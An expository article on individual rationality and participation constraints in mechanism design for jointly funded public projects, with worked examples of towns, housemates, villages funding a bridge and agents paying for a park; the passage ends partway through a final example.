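# Individual rationality and participation constraints when agents pay toward public projects

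## Paying for shared projects: the basic ideas

Individual rationality requires that a scheme that collects money from people and spends it for them leave each person at least as well off as they would be without it. The requirement comes from mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how to write rules for people who have their own interests and know things the rule-maker does not. It is easy to apply to an ordinary sale, since someone who refuses to buy a sofa goes without one. It is harder to apply when a group pays for something that everybody shares, because a person who refuses to pay may well use it anyway.

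*Coordinating Monetary Contributions in Participatory Budgeting* (Aziz, Gujar and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example that helps define the basic terms. Three towns are considering a concert hall, a shelter and a pool. The table lists each project's cost, its value to each town, and how much each town can spend (in millions, say).

| | Hall | Shelter | Pool | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 5 | 4 | 2 | |
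| Worth to Town A | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Worth to Town B | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Worth to Town C | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

"Worth" has an exact meaning here. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define an agent's value for a project as the payment that would leave her indifferent between paying it to have the project and paying nothing to go without. (An agent is any participant: a person, a household, a town. The value can be negative, since someone who lives next door to the concert hall might pay to stop it.)

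Town A or Town B could buy the pool alone, but would gain nothing by spending 2 on something worth 2 to it. No town can afford the hall or the shelter alone. Together, though, the towns have 6, exactly the price of the shelter plus the pool. If all three spend their full budgets on those two projects, Town A gets projects worth 3 for a payment of 2, Town B gets 4 for 3, and Town C gets 4 for 1.

The towns must decide which projects to build and who pays how much. A mechanism is a rule that determines both from what the agents report about their values and the money they have. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a background paper for that year's economics prize, traces the idea to Leonid Hurwicz, one of the winners. In 1960, Hurwicz described a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to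 every possible collection of messages.

### Free riding, honesty and efficiency

The shelter and the pool are public projects if residents of all three towns can use them no matter which towns paid. A ticket gate that kept non-payers out would change that. Public projects allow free riding, which means enjoying a project while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose the towns have agreed on the shelter and the pool, and Town B then keeps its 3. The other two still have 3 between them. If they go ahead with the pool, Town B gains 2 without paying, whereas it would have gained 1 by paying.

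A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only her own choice. The outcome where every town pays is not an equilibrium here, at least if the others would go ahead with the pool without Town B. The outcome where no town pays is an equilibrium, because a town acting alone could buy at most the pool, and it would gain nothing by paying a price equal to the pool's full value to it.

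Another concern is honesty, because only Town A knows what the pool is worth to it. Suppose the towns build the pool whenever the reported values add up to at least its cost of 2, and split the cost in proportion to the reports. With honest reports of 2, 2 and 1, they pay 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. But if Town A claims that the pool is worth nothing to it, the other reports still add up to 3, so the pool is still built and Town A pays nothing. A mechanism is strategyproof if no agent can ever gain from a false report, whatever the others report, so this one is not strategyproof.

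Osborne and Rubinstein's first example of a strategyproof rule is a majority vote with no payments, where a supporter who votes no can only hurt herself. But a vote ignores how much people care, so a majority that would lose slightly can block a project that would greatly benefit a few. Paul Samuelson conjectured in 1954 that no mechanism could secure an efficient amount of public goods, because people would understate their interest in them. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, it came as a surprise when Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found strategyproof rules in the early 1970s that pick the right projects. The payments under these rules, however, typically do not add up to the cost.

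Budget balance means that the payments match the cost. The strict version requires an exact match, while the weak version only rules out a deficit. The towns' payments of 2, 3 and 1 add up to the cost of 6, so they meet the strict version.

An outcome is Pareto efficient if no other feasible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose Towns A and B build only the pool and pay 1 each, so that all three towns gain 1. This is not Pareto efficient, because building the shelter too, with Towns A, B and C paying 2, 3 and 1, would still give Towns A and B a gain of 1 each and would raise Town C's gain to 3. Total welfare is the sum of everyone's gains, which equals total value minus total cost when the budget is balanced. It is 11 − 6 = 5 for the shelter and pool together, 3 for the pool alone and 2 for the hall.

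A project can raise total welfare and still leave some individuals worse off. The hall would leave the towns better off in total, but Towns A and C can raise only 3 toward it, so Town B would have to pay at least 2 for something worth 1 to it. In a starker example from Aziz and colleagues, a single project costs 1. It is worth 2 to an agent with no money and nothing to an agent with a budget of 1. Total welfare is highest if the second agent pays the full cost and gets nothing in return.

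### The participation constraint

To rule such outcomes out, designers add a participation constraint. For agent $i$ it reads

$$u_i(\text{taking part}) \;\ge\; u_i(\text{outside option}),$$

where $u_i$ is the agent's utility, a number for how well off she is, and the outside option is what she gets if she does not take part. A mechanism is individually rational if the inequality holds for every agent. The rest of the subject turns on the right-hand side.

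Introductory treatments often set the utility of not participating to zero, as *Mechanism Design*, a thesis chapter on the basics of the field, does. Zero is right for an auction, where a bidder who stays away wins nothing and pays nothing. In *Foundations of Mechanism Design*, Garg, Narahari and Gujar instead use a general term, the utility of withdrawing, which can differ from agent to agent. With public projects, the modeler has to justify a particular value for that term, because an agent who refuses to pay may still consume whatever the participants produce, as *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations* points out. The outside option might therefore be no project, the best project the agent can fund alone, or whatever the others still build. The choice matters for Town B, whose gain of 1 from the shelter and the pool is more than the 0 it would get with no project but less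 than the 2 it would get from a free pool.

### Before or after the facts are in

A promise that nobody will lose on average is weaker than a promise that nobody will lose. Mechanism designers therefore distinguish three moments at which an agent might still walk away. Ex ante, she does not yet know her own value. At the interim stage she knows her own value and nobody else's. Ex post, everyone has reported and she can see the outcome. Garg and colleagues write the constraints like this:

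- ex ante: $E[u_i(f(\theta),\theta_i)] \ge E[\underline{u}_i(\theta_i)]$
- interim: $E[u_i(f(\theta),\theta_i) \mid \theta_i] \ge \underline{u}_i(\theta_i)$ for every $\theta_i$
- ex post: $u_i(f(\theta),\theta_i) \ge \underline{u}_i(\theta_i)$ for every $\theta$

Here $\theta_i$ is agent $i$'s private information (in these examples, her value), $\theta$ lists all agents' private information, $f(\theta)$ is the mechanism's outcome, and $\underline{u}_i$ is agent $i$'s utility if she withdraws. $E$ averages over what the agent does not yet know.

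Two housemates are deciding whether to buy a sofa that costs 100. Each values it at either 80 or 30, with equal chances and independently of the other. They buy it unless both value it at 30, since only then is their combined value less than the cost. The outside option is no sofa and no payment, so the right-hand side of the participation constraint is 0.

Suppose they always split the cost equally. If both value the sofa at 80, each gains 30. If their values differ, the one who values it at 80 gains 30 and the one who values it at 30 loses 20. Ex ante, each housemate faces four equally likely results, 30, 30, −20 and 0, which average 10, so the equal split passes. It fails at the interim stage, because a housemate who knows that her value is 30 has an even chance of losing 20 and expects to lose 10. It also fails ex post, because one housemate ends up 20 worse off when the values differ.

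Other ways of splitting the bill when the values differ give other verdicts. (When both values are 80, each housemate pays 50 in every row.)

| Payments at values 80 and 30 | Gain at 80 | Gain at 30 | Ex ante average | Interim average at 80 | Interim average at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 30 | −20 | 10 | 30 | −10 |
| 100 and 0 | −20 | 30 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 75 and 25 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17.5 | 2.5 |

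The ex ante average is 10 in every row because the housemates start out in identical positions and the total gain does not depend on who pays. The 100/0 split passes at the interim stage but fails ex post, since a housemate can end up paying 100 for a sofa worth 80 to her. The 75/25 split passes at every stage. Garg and colleagues note that any mechanism that is individually rational ex post is also individually rational at the interim stage, and therefore ex ante. This is because an inequality that holds in every case also holds on average.

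Which participation constraint a group needs depends on when people can back out. Housemates who accept a cost-sharing rule when they move in, and cannot escape it later, need only the ex ante constraint. If someone can see the final bill and refuse it, the group needs the ex post constraint. *Mechanism Design* cautions that the interim constraint's guarantee is only as good as the agent's beliefs about what the others will report.

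The calculations for the 75/25 split assume honest reports. But a housemate who values the sofa at 80 can say 30 and pay 25 instead of 50 whenever the other says 80. No other split removes this incentive to lie. When both values are 80, the payments add up to 100, so at least one housemate pays 50 or more. If she claimed a value of 30 instead, the ex post constraint would cap her payment at 30, and they would still buy the sofa. The equal split is strategyproof, but it fails the interim participation constraint.

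### Two models of money

Every calculation so far has subtracted the payment from the value. That is quasi-linear utility,

$$u_i(W,x) = v_i(W) - x_i,$$

where $W$ is the set of funded projects, $v_i(W)$ is what they are worth to agent $i$, and $x_i$ is what she pays. Money that she does not spend is still hers, and a unit of it is always worth one unit. Aziz and colleagues adopt this model because their towns and flatmates can put leftover funds to use themselves. If the comparison is with no project and no payment, an agent is worse off when she pays more than the funded projects are worth to her. The requirement $v_i(W) \ge x_i$, which rules that out, goes by the name of weak participation.

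Some money does not work this way. Italian taxpayers can direct 0.5% of their income tax to a non-profit organisation of their choice, and more than 10 million of them did so in 2017, for a total of over 300 million euros. That is the opening example of Brandl, Brandt and colleagues (2020), in *Funding Public Projects*. A taxpayer cannot keep the 0.5%, so there is no sense in subtracting it from her utility. Much the same goes for donors who have already set aside part of their income for charity. This is earmarked money: the agent cares only how much of it, her own and other people's, reaches projects that she approves. Aziz and Ganguly (2021), in *Participatory Funding Coordination*, whose first illustration is a group of housemates chipping in for a TV and a games console, write

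$$u_i(S) = \sum_{c \in S \cap A_i} w(c),$$

where $S$ is the set of funded projects, $A_i$ the set that agent $i$ approves, and $w(c)$ the cost of project $c$. Her own payment does not appear in the formula at all. The usual worry about public goods, that people will contribute too little, recedes in this model. Brandl and colleagues worry instead that the money will go to the wrong projects.

"Worse off" needs a different meaning here, because the agent does not mind parting with the money itself. Aziz and Ganguly use a condition called minimal return, $u_i(S) \ge x_i$, which means that total spending on the projects an agent approves is at least what she paid. A donor who pays 10 and sees only 6 go to projects she approves is worse off, since she could have given the whole 10 to causes she likes (assuming those causes can use a sum that small). Pooling makes it easy to exceed this minimum.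 In one of their examples, three agents with budgets of 3, 3 and 1 all approve a project that costs 7. If they fund it together, the agent who paid 1 gets 7 spent on a project she approves.

Weak participation and minimal return look almost the same when written out, but a payment can satisfy one and violate the other. Under quasi-linear utility, Town B loses 1 by paying 2 toward a hall worth 1 to it, so weak participation fails. Suppose instead that the 2 comes from a grant that Town B can spend only on shared amenities, and that it approves of the hall. Then 5 goes to a project it approves of in return for its 2, and minimal return easily holds. The reverse can also happen. Someone who values a project at 10 loses nothing by paying 2, even if the project costs only 1 and the rest goes to something she has no use for, so weak participation holds. If her money is earmarked, minimal return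 fails because half of her contribution goes to something she has no use for.

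## What an agent gets by staying out

Three villages are considering a bridge. It is worth 60 to Ashby, 50 to Brook and 10 to Combe (in thousands), and anyone could cross it, no matter which villages paid. Suppose for now that each village has plenty of money and knows how much the others value the bridge. How much each would pay depends on what it would get by staying out.

### Three baselines

Write $v_i(W)$ for agent $i$'s value for a set of projects $W$, as before, and $c(W)$ for what the set costs. There are three common choices for her outside option $\underline{u}_i$:

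- the endowment baseline, $\underline{u}_i = 0$: she keeps her money and nobody builds anything;
- the autarky baseline, $\underline{u}_i = \max_W\,[v_i(W) - c(W)]$: she funds whatever she would most like to fund alone, which may be nothing, so this is never below 0;
- the free-riding baseline, $\underline{u}_i = v_i(W_{-i})$: she pays nothing and enjoys $W_{-i}$, the projects that the others build without her.

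The most she will pay toward $W$ is then $v_i(W) - \underline{u}_i$.

The free-riding baseline depends on what the others would do if an agent stayed out. For the villages, we assume that the other two build the bridge whenever their combined benefit is at least its cost. In the general definition in *Voluntary Participation in the Design of Non-excludable Public Goods Provision Mechanisms* (Saijo and Yamato 2008), the remaining agents go through the mechanism without her. If this could lead to several outcomes, she assumes the one that is worst for her.

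Suppose the bridge costs 90. No village would build it alone, so the endowment and autarky baselines are both 0 for everyone, and Ashby, Brook and Combe would pay up to 60, 50 and 10. The option to free ride changes only Combe's limit. Without Ashby, the other two villages value the bridge at 60, and without Brook, at 70. Both totals are below 90, so the bridge would not be built if either stayed out. But Ashby and Brook together value the bridge at 110, so they would build it without Combe, and Combe will not pay anything.

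Now suppose the bridge costs 55. Ashby could build it alone and gain 5, so under the autarky baseline it will pay at most 55. Brook and Combe together value the bridge at 60, Ashby and Combe at 70, and Ashby and Brook at 110, so any two villages would build it without the third. Therefore, no village will pay under the free-riding baseline.

| Cost | Baseline | Ashby pays at most | Brook pays at most | Combe pays at most | Total |
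|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Endowment | 60 | 50 | 10 | 120 |
| 90 | Autarky | 60 | 50 | 10 | 120 |
| 90 | Free riding | 60 | 50 | 0 | 110 |
| 55 | Endowment | 60 | 50 | 10 | 120 |
| 55 | Autarky | 55 | 50 | 10 | 115 |
| 55 | Free riding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The villages can pay for the bridge if the total is at least its cost. If the bridge costs 90, they can pay for it under all three baselines. If it costs 55, they can pay for it under the first two but not under free riding.

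Autarky and free riding are both at least as demanding as the endowment baseline, but neither is always more demanding than the other. If the bridge, which costs 55, were worth 60 to Ashby and only 10 to each of the others, the others would not build it without Ashby, so Ashby could not free ride. It could still gain 5 by building alone.

### Why the cheaper bridge is the problem

It seems backwards that the villages can fund the expensive bridge and not the cheap one. The reason is that under free riding, a village pays only if the others would not build without it. Let $V$ be the bridge's total value, 120, and $c$ its cost. The others build without village $i$ if $V - v_i \ge c$, which is the same as

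$$v_i \le V - c.$$

The right-hand side is the total gain from the bridge. So a village is indispensable, and will pay, only if it values the bridge at more than this gain. At a cost of 90, the gain is 30, and both Ashby and Brook value the bridge at more than that. At a cost of 55, the gain is 65, and no village does. Lowering the cost increases the total gain, which makes it harder for any village to be indispensable.

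Under the free-riding baseline, the villages can fund the bridge if it costs more than 70 and at most 120, but not if it costs 70 or less. At a cost of 65, for example, Ashby is the only indispensable village, and it will pay at most 60.

The other two baselines never cause this trouble, at least when everyone's values are known and nobody is short of money. If a village values the bridge at more than the bridge costs, that village would pay the whole cost. Otherwise, each village will pay up to its full value, and the values add up to at least the cost whenever the bridge is worth building.

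A total of 0 does not mean that the cheap bridge will never exist. If it came to that, Ashby would sooner build it alone and gain 5 than go without. What the 0 means is that no way of splitting the bill leaves each village as well off as it would be if it were the only one to stay out. Those three outside options are worth 60, 50 and 10, a total of 120, while the bridge produces a gain of only 65. They could not all come true anyway, since Ashby is counting on Brook and Combe to build, Brook is counting on Ashby and Combe, and so on. (The requirement called equilibrium participation holds the others' payments fixed instead of letting them reconsider. That makes a big difference for a bridge with a fixed cost.)

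What a village gets by staying out therefore depends largely on what it expects the others to do. Saijo and Yamato treat the free-riding and endowment baselines as the two ends of a scale. At the optimistic, free-riding end, an agent who stays out expects everybody else to take part. At the pessimistic, endowment end, she expects everybody else to stay out too, so that nobody builds anything. In between, she expects some number $t$ of the others to stay out, and Saijo and Yamato's condition requires that she prefer taking part whichever $t$ agents those are.

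Suppose the bridge costs 55 and $t = 1$. If Ashby and one other village stay out, the remaining village will not build, so Ashby would pay up to 60 to prevent that. Brook and Combe still will not pay, because the other absentee might not be Ashby, in which case Ashby would build alone. The most the villages would pay in total is therefore 60, which covers the bridge if Ashby pays all 55. With $t = 2$, the total is 120 again.

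Saijo and Yamato also work out how pessimistic an agent has to be before she joins in. In one of their models, $n$ identical agents can fund a public good at any level. Each agent's utility is $x + \beta \ln y$, where $x$ is the money she has left and $y$ is the total spent on the public good. A Lindahl mechanism gives each participant a personal price per unit of the good, chosen so that all participants want the same amount. Each participant then pays $\beta$, so $k$ participants spend $k\beta$ in total.

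If everyone takes part, the public good gets $n\beta$. If an agent stays out and $t$ others do the same, it gets $(n-1-t)\beta$. Taking part costs her $\beta$ and raises her utility from the public good by $\beta \ln \frac{n}{n-1-t}$. She is better off taking part only if that logarithm is at least 1, which is to say if

$$n-1-t \;\le\; \frac{n}{e} \approx 0.37\,n.$$

So she joins only if she thinks that no more than about 37% of the group would pay without her. In a group of 10, she has to expect at least 6 of the other 9 to stay out, and in a group of 100, at least 63 of the other 99.

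### Why compare with no project at all?

If people can free ride, the endowment baseline looks like a strange requirement, because refusing to pay may not leave an agent with only her endowment. The baseline came from the study of private goods, such as bread, where one person's use leaves less for everyone else. Hurwicz assumed there that the designer of a mechanism must allow everyone a no-trade option. *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations* points out that the endowment baseline follows naturally from this assumption, since someone who refuses to trade keeps what she brought. In *Incentive Compatibility*, Ledyard (2018) calls a mechanism with a no-trade option "non-coercive in a limited sense".

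That reasoning does not fit a bridge, so Green and Laffont (1979), in *Incentives in Public Decision-Making*, gave the constraint another foundation. According to *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations*, they argued that it rests on an ethical belief, namely that each agent has a natural right to her endowment and to the welfare she would get from consuming it. Spelled out, the argument goes something like this:

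1. Someone who refuses to pay for a public project may still enjoy it.
2. So the endowment baseline does not describe what she gets by refusing.
3. Each person has a natural right to her endowment and to the welfare that consuming it would give her.
4. A mechanism that leaves her with less welfare than that violates her right.
5. So a mechanism must leave each person at least as well off as she would be with her endowment and no project, whatever she might get by free riding.

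Not every agent can refuse to pay and still use the project. When the bridge costs 90, Combe can refuse and still cross it, but if Ashby or Brook refuses, the bridge isn't built. An indispensable agent who refuses is left with her endowment, so using the endowment as her benchmark needs no ethical argument. A planner could try to make every village indispensable by announcing that there will be no bridge unless all three pay. But this works only if the villages believe it, and when the bridge costs 55, any two of them would want to build it without the third.

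The endowment baseline may still be accurate even where free riding is possible. An agent who expects everyone else to give up if she does would see her alternative as having no project. So would a village if all three villages had to approve the scheme before it could start.

The natural right to refuse a mechanism is the most contentious part. Grüner (2023), in *Freedom*, asks why anyone should have this right when it can make an efficient outcome impossible. This can happen when people have private information, whereas a benevolent planner who may ignore participation constraints can always reach an efficient outcome if money can change hands. Grüner answers that nobody can count on a benevolent planner. In the model, people choose constitutional rules before they know what decisions will come up. Later, a randomly chosen ruler or a pair of competing politicians picks the mechanism.

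Whether people should want a right to refuse depends on the problem. For mandatory vaccination, Grüner finds a case for requiring rulers to treat equal people equally. For limits on free speech, equal treatment may not be enough, and only the right to reject the mechanism prevents inefficient and very unequal outcomes. This seems to me a stronger defense of that right than an appeal to natural rights, but it supports a somewhat different baseline. Grüner's constraint protects the utility a person would get if everybody acted independently. If Ashby would have built the 55 bridge alone, Brook and Combe would have had a free bridge, and a mechanism that charged them anything would violate their constraints.

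The constraint protects an agent's welfare rather than a right to keep its money. Taking 9 from Combe for a bridge worth 10 to Combe respects the constraint even if Combe objected, because Combe ends up better off. Someone who thinks of the endowment as property would say that this protects too little, since Combe's consent matters too. The constraint also forbids a levy that costs a rich household slightly more than it gets back, even if the money saves a poor household from a flood, so someone who cares mostly about need would say that it protects too much.

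If we accept the argument, it limits what an authority may take, but we can't use it to predict what people will pay. If the bridge costs 55, charging the villages 27, 23 and 5 would leave each better off than having no bridge, though each would rather use it without paying. If the villages belong to a county that can collect these charges, the county may build the bridge without violating anyone's right.

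But it is not clear why the right should cover only the welfare from *consuming* the endowment, since someone who owns money can normally also spend it on a bridge. If the county charged Ashby 58 for a larger scheme in which only the bridge, which costs 55, was of use to Ashby, Ashby would gain 2. That is better than having no bridge but worse than the 5 it could have gained by building the bridge alone. If the right covers what people can do with their endowments, the baseline should be autarky.

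### What happens when only the villages know their values

Switching to autarky matters a great deal when the villages' values are private and a planner has to rely on their reports.

Ledyard and Roberts (1975), in *On the Incentive Problem with Public Goods*, showed that in economies with public goods, no mechanism can be strategyproof, Pareto efficient and individually rational, even if individual rationality only requires that agents do at least as well as they would by keeping their endowments. Hurwicz had proved the equivalent result for private goods in 1972.

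The housemates with the sofa faced a version of this conflict, and so do the villages with the bridge that costs 90. Suppose a mechanism had all three properties, and the villages honestly reported values of 60, 50 and 10.

- If Ashby reported 31 instead, the reports would add up to 91, so an efficient mechanism would still build the bridge. The endowment constraint would cap Ashby's payment at 31. So the mechanism cannot charge an honest Ashby more than 31, or Ashby would lie.
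- If Brook reported 21, the reports would again add up to 91. So the mechanism cannot charge Brook more than 21.
- If Combe reported 0, the reports would add up to 110. So the mechanism cannot charge Combe anything.

That makes at most 52 toward a cost of 90.

Each of these lies works because an efficient mechanism has to build the bridge anyway. If the planner gives up efficiency, the conflict goes away. For example, the planner could fix shares of 45, 40 and 5 in advance, ask each village for a yes or no, and build only if all three say yes. No village could then gain by lying or end up worse off than with no bridge. But if the bridge were worth only 4 to Combe, Combe would say no, and the villages would lose a bridge worth 114 to them in total.

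Requiring both strategyproofness and voluntary participation, along with some further conditions, leaves more or less only rules like unanimity and minimum demand. *Binary public decisions with a status quo* (Athanasiou and Valletta, 2023) studies choices between keeping things as they are and one public alternative. Among the strategyproof, feasible mechanisms that satisfy voluntary participation and are not dominated by another strategyproof, feasible mechanism, only unanimity is anonymous, meaning that it does not depend on agents' identities. For a public good that comes in different amounts, *Strategy-proof and individually rational social choice functions for public good economies* (Serizawa, 1996) combines strategyproofness and individual rationality with two further conditions, and arrives at cost-sharing schemes in which the smallest demand determines the amount.

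Saijo (1991), in *Incentive compatibility and individual rationality in public good economies*, showed that with public goods, no strategyproof mechanism, even an inefficient one, guarantees each agent her autarky baseline, which is what she could achieve alone with her endowment and the available technology.

A strategyproof mechanism has to work for any values the villages might have, so suppose the bridge costs 55 and is worth 60 to each of the two villages, Ashby and Brook.

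Ashby could gain 5 by building alone, so the mechanism must leave it with a gain of at least 5. Without a bridge, that gain would have to be cash from the other two, who would then be worse off than if they had not taken part. So whenever Ashby reports 60, the mechanism must build the bridge, whatever the others report. Brook can then report 0, get the bridge and owe nothing, so a strategyproof mechanism cannot charge Brook even if Brook reports 60. The same is true of Combe. By the same argument with Ashby and Brook swapped, the mechanism cannot charge Ashby when Brook reports 60. So when both report 60, nobody pays, and there is no money for the bridge.

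The mechanism had to build because Ashby could build alone, and the argument did not rely on efficiency. Under the endowment baseline, a planner can refuse to build when someone reports a low value, and the risk of losing the bridge gives the villages a reason to report honestly. Under the autarky baseline, the planner loses that threat. Fixed shares of 30, 20 and 5 for the 55 bridge keep the threat but violate the autarky constraint, because if Combe says no, Ashby gets nothing, which is 5 less than it could have gained by itself.

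Saijo found no such conflict when there are only private goods. A rule under which each person produces for herself would be strategyproof and would give her exactly her autarky utility. The same rule would not be strategyproof for bridges, because Ashby could claim not to want one and then walk across the one Brook builds.

The conflict also disappears if no village could value the bridge at more than it costs. Then no village would build alone, so the autarky and endowment baselines are the same, and fixed shares with a veto satisfy both. That may be a fair assumption for a large bridge, but it is a poor one for projects like path repairs, where a village could usually do a little worthwhile work with its own money.

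Both impossibility results require truthful reporting to be each agent's best choice whatever the others report. Economists had more success when they required only a Nash equilibrium. Saijo and Yamato (2009) recount in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation* that Hurwicz and Mark Walker designed mechanisms around 1980 whose equilibria are efficient and leave everyone at least as well off as with their endowments. Many economists concluded that the free-rider problem was solved in theory. Saijo and Yamato disagree because these mechanisms assume that everyone must take part.

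## When staying out is a move in the game

An agent who takes part in a mechanism like Hurwicz's or Walker's may be able to ignore the bill she ends up with. She may also be able to refuse to take part, before the bills are set. The timing matters because the others can adjust to an early refusal but not to a late one.

### Paying the bill or keeping the money

Paul Healy, in *Equilibrium Participation in Public Goods Allocations*, looks at agents who already have their bills. Each agent either pays in full or withholds the whole amount, and the planner then builds as much as the money that came in will buy. The outcome satisfies equilibrium participation if every agent prefers paying her share to withholding it while the others pay theirs:

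$$u_i(\omega_i - t_i,\; F(T)) \;\ge\; u_i(\omega_i,\; F(T_{-i})) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

Here $\omega_i$ is agent $i$'s endowment, $t_i$ is her bill, $T$ is the sum of all the bills, $T_{-i}$ is the sum without hers, and $F$ gives the amount of the public good that a sum of money buys. (An agent who receives money instead of paying has nothing to withhold, so she always takes part.)

In Healy's main example, two agents with 50 each can pay for a public good that costs 10 per unit. We can think of the good as a park measured in hectares. A park of $y$ hectares is worth $21y - 2y^2$ to agent 1 and $77y - 9y^2$ to agent 2. The efficient size is 4 hectares, because at that size a little more park is worth 5 per hectare to each agent, and their combined value of 10 equals the cost. So the agents need to raise 40.

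Since they value extra land equally at that size, it seems natural to charge them 20 each, as a Lindahl mechanism would. The table shows each agent's utility, with agent 1's first.

| Bills of 20 and 20 | Agent 2 pays | Agent 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pays | 82, 194 | 64, 168 |
| Agent 1 withholds | 84, 148 | 50, 50 |

If agent 1 withholds, the park shrinks from 4 hectares to 2. Agent 1 loses 18 in value and saves 20, so withholding is better for agent 1. Agent 2 would still rather pay than have no park, so the two agents end up with 2 hectares, and their total gain falls from 176 to 132.

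Now suppose that the mechanism charges agent 1 30 and agent 2 only 10.

| Bills of 30 and 10 | Agent 2 pays | Agent 2 withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 pays | 72, 204 | 65, 200 |
| Agent 1 withholds | 69, 108 | 50, 50 |

If agent 1 withholds now, only 1 hectare is left. Agent 1 would save 30 but lose 33 in value, so agent 1 pays. Agent 2 would save 10 by withholding but lose 14, so agent 2 pays too.

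Raising agent 1's bill makes her more willing to pay it, because each additional hectare is worth less than the one before. With a bill of 20, her refusal removes only the third and fourth hectares, which she does not value much. With a bill of 30, it removes the second as well. Agent 1 will pay a share of the 40 only if that share is at least 25, and agent 2 only if it is at least about 5.6. The remedy is not especially fair, since agent 1 pays three times as much as agent 2 but gains only 22 from the arrangement, while agent 2 gains 154.

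It also works for only a limited number of people. Suppose agent 2 had the same preferences as agent 1. The efficient park would still be 4 hectares and cost 40, but each agent would need a bill of at least 25 to keep them from withholding, for a total of 50. The mechanism could still charge one of them the whole 40 and the other nothing. The one who paid would gain 12 and the other would gain 52. In a larger group, it becomes harder to find someone who can afford such a bill and would rather pay it than go without.

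Sometimes no bill is large enough. Suppose that Ashby and Brook want to light the road between them, and that each meter costs 1 and is worth 0.75 to each village. Lighting a meter is worth 1.5 in total, so they should light the whole road. But whatever Ashby's bill is, withholding it saves 1 for every meter that goes dark and loses only 0.75, and the same is true for Brook. The only outcome that satisfies equilibrium participation is a dark road. Healy shows that there are such cases for groups of every size, and points out that they don't depend on a coincidence of numbers. All it takes is that the public good comes in any amount, that more of it is worth having for the group, and that no single agent ever values another unit at what it costs. (A bridge with a fixed cost is another matter, since withholding may cancel it.)

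### Stricter than one requirement, looser than another

In the park example, the equal bills satisfy the endowment baseline, since 82 and 194 are both more than the 50 that each agent started with. But they fail equilibrium participation. Healy proves that bills that satisfy equilibrium participation also satisfy the endowment baseline, as long as more of the public good never hurts anyone. An agent who withholds keeps her whole endowment and perhaps gets some of the public good too, so if paying is better than withholding, it is also better than the endowment alone.

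The stricter requirement is that the outcome be a Nash equilibrium of voluntary giving, where each agent chooses how much to give. The bills of 30 and 10 fail this test. If agent 2 gives 10, agent 1 does best by giving 17.5, for a utility of about 75 instead of 72. In the only equilibrium of voluntary giving, agent 2 buys about 3.7 hectares alone and agent 1 gives nothing. Any equilibrium of voluntary giving satisfies equilibrium participation, because each agent could have chosen to give nothing and would not have been better off.

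The two differ in whether partial payments are possible. Agent 1 pays 30 because the only alternative is to pay nothing. If agent 1 could send 17.5 and the planner would accept it, the arrangement would break down. Equilibrium participation is therefore the right test for something like a membership fee, but too lenient if people can pay part of what they owe without consequences.

### Why large groups have more trouble

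Suppose 10 equally rich households each pay a fifth of their wealth for street lighting. If one household withholds its payment, the lighting budget falls by a tenth, which that household might notice. With 1,000 households, the budget falls by a thousandth, but the household still saves a fifth of its wealth.

Healy proves that as each agent in a group is replaced by more and more copies, the outcomes that satisfy equilibrium participation converge to the initial endowment, with none of the public good. Each of an agent's $R$ copies gets $1/R$ of the original's wealth. A copy cares about the share of her wealth that she keeps, so losing a tenth of it hurts her as much as losing a tenth hurt the original. The technology for producing the public good stays the same. The theorem applies to any group whose preferences are continuous, for whom more is never worse, and whose cost of producing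 another unit of the public good never falls as they produce more.

The proof supposes that the amount of the public good does not shrink to zero and derives a contradiction:

1. If the amount stays above some fixed level for ever larger groups, its cost stays above some fixed amount $C$.
2. If there were $I$ agents to begin with, there are now $RI$, so somebody pays at least the average, $C/(RI)$. Her wealth is $\omega_i/R$, so she pays at least a fraction $C/(I\omega_i)$ of it. The $R$ has canceled out, so this fraction does not shrink as the group grows.
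3. She cannot pay more than her wealth, which shrinks toward zero. So the effect of her payment on the public good also shrinks toward zero.
4. Once the group is large enough, she is giving up a substantial share of her wealth for a difference that hardly matters to her, so she would rather withhold.

The theorem assumes that the group's total wealth stays the same as more people share it. It fails if every copy of an agent has the same wealth as the original, which is the more usual way to enlarge an economy. Suppose that one of the original agents would rather spend all her wealth on the public good than keep it. The mechanism can then charge one of her copies her entire wealth and everyone else nothing. This satisfies equilibrium participation no matter how many people there are, because that copy would still rather pay than keep her wealth.

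Newcomers to a growing town usually bring their own wealth, so in that respect the second way of enlarging the group seems more realistic. But the counterexample preserves only the amount of the public good that one resident would pay for alone, and the efficient amount may be far larger. Healy takes the theorem to mean that large groups need some power of coercion, and observes that governments exist and do provide public goods.

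### Refusing before the mechanism starts

The bills of 30 and 10 for the park worked because agent 2's payment did not depend on whether agent 1 paid. If agent 1 announces in advance that it will not take part, agent 2 can respond.

Saijo and Yamato modeled participation in 1999 as a two-stage game. First, all agents decide at the same time whether to join the mechanism. Then everyone learns who joined, and the participants play the mechanism among themselves. The others keep their money and enjoy whatever the participants produce. Full participation is an equilibrium if nobody would do better than they do by joining if they were the only one to stay out, a payoff known as the free-riding baseline.

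If agent 1 does not join, agent 2 will buy 3.7 hectares alone, the amount that suits it best. Agent 1 then has a utility of about 100 without paying anything, compared with 72 under the bills of 30 and 10. It would pay at most about 1.5 for the remaining 0.3 hectares. If agent 2 does not join, agent 1 will buy 2.75 hectares alone, so agent 2 would pay at most about 20 for the full park. Together they would pay less than 22 toward a cost of 40, so no division of the bill gets both to join.

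A case in Saijo and Yamato's work shows that the problem does not come from any particular mechanism. Two agents each have 10 units of money, and each unit buys one unit of the public good. Each agent has the utility function $x^{0.6}y^{0.4}$, where $x$ is the money she has left and $y$ is the amount of the public good. An agent on her own would spend 4 of her 10 units on the public good.

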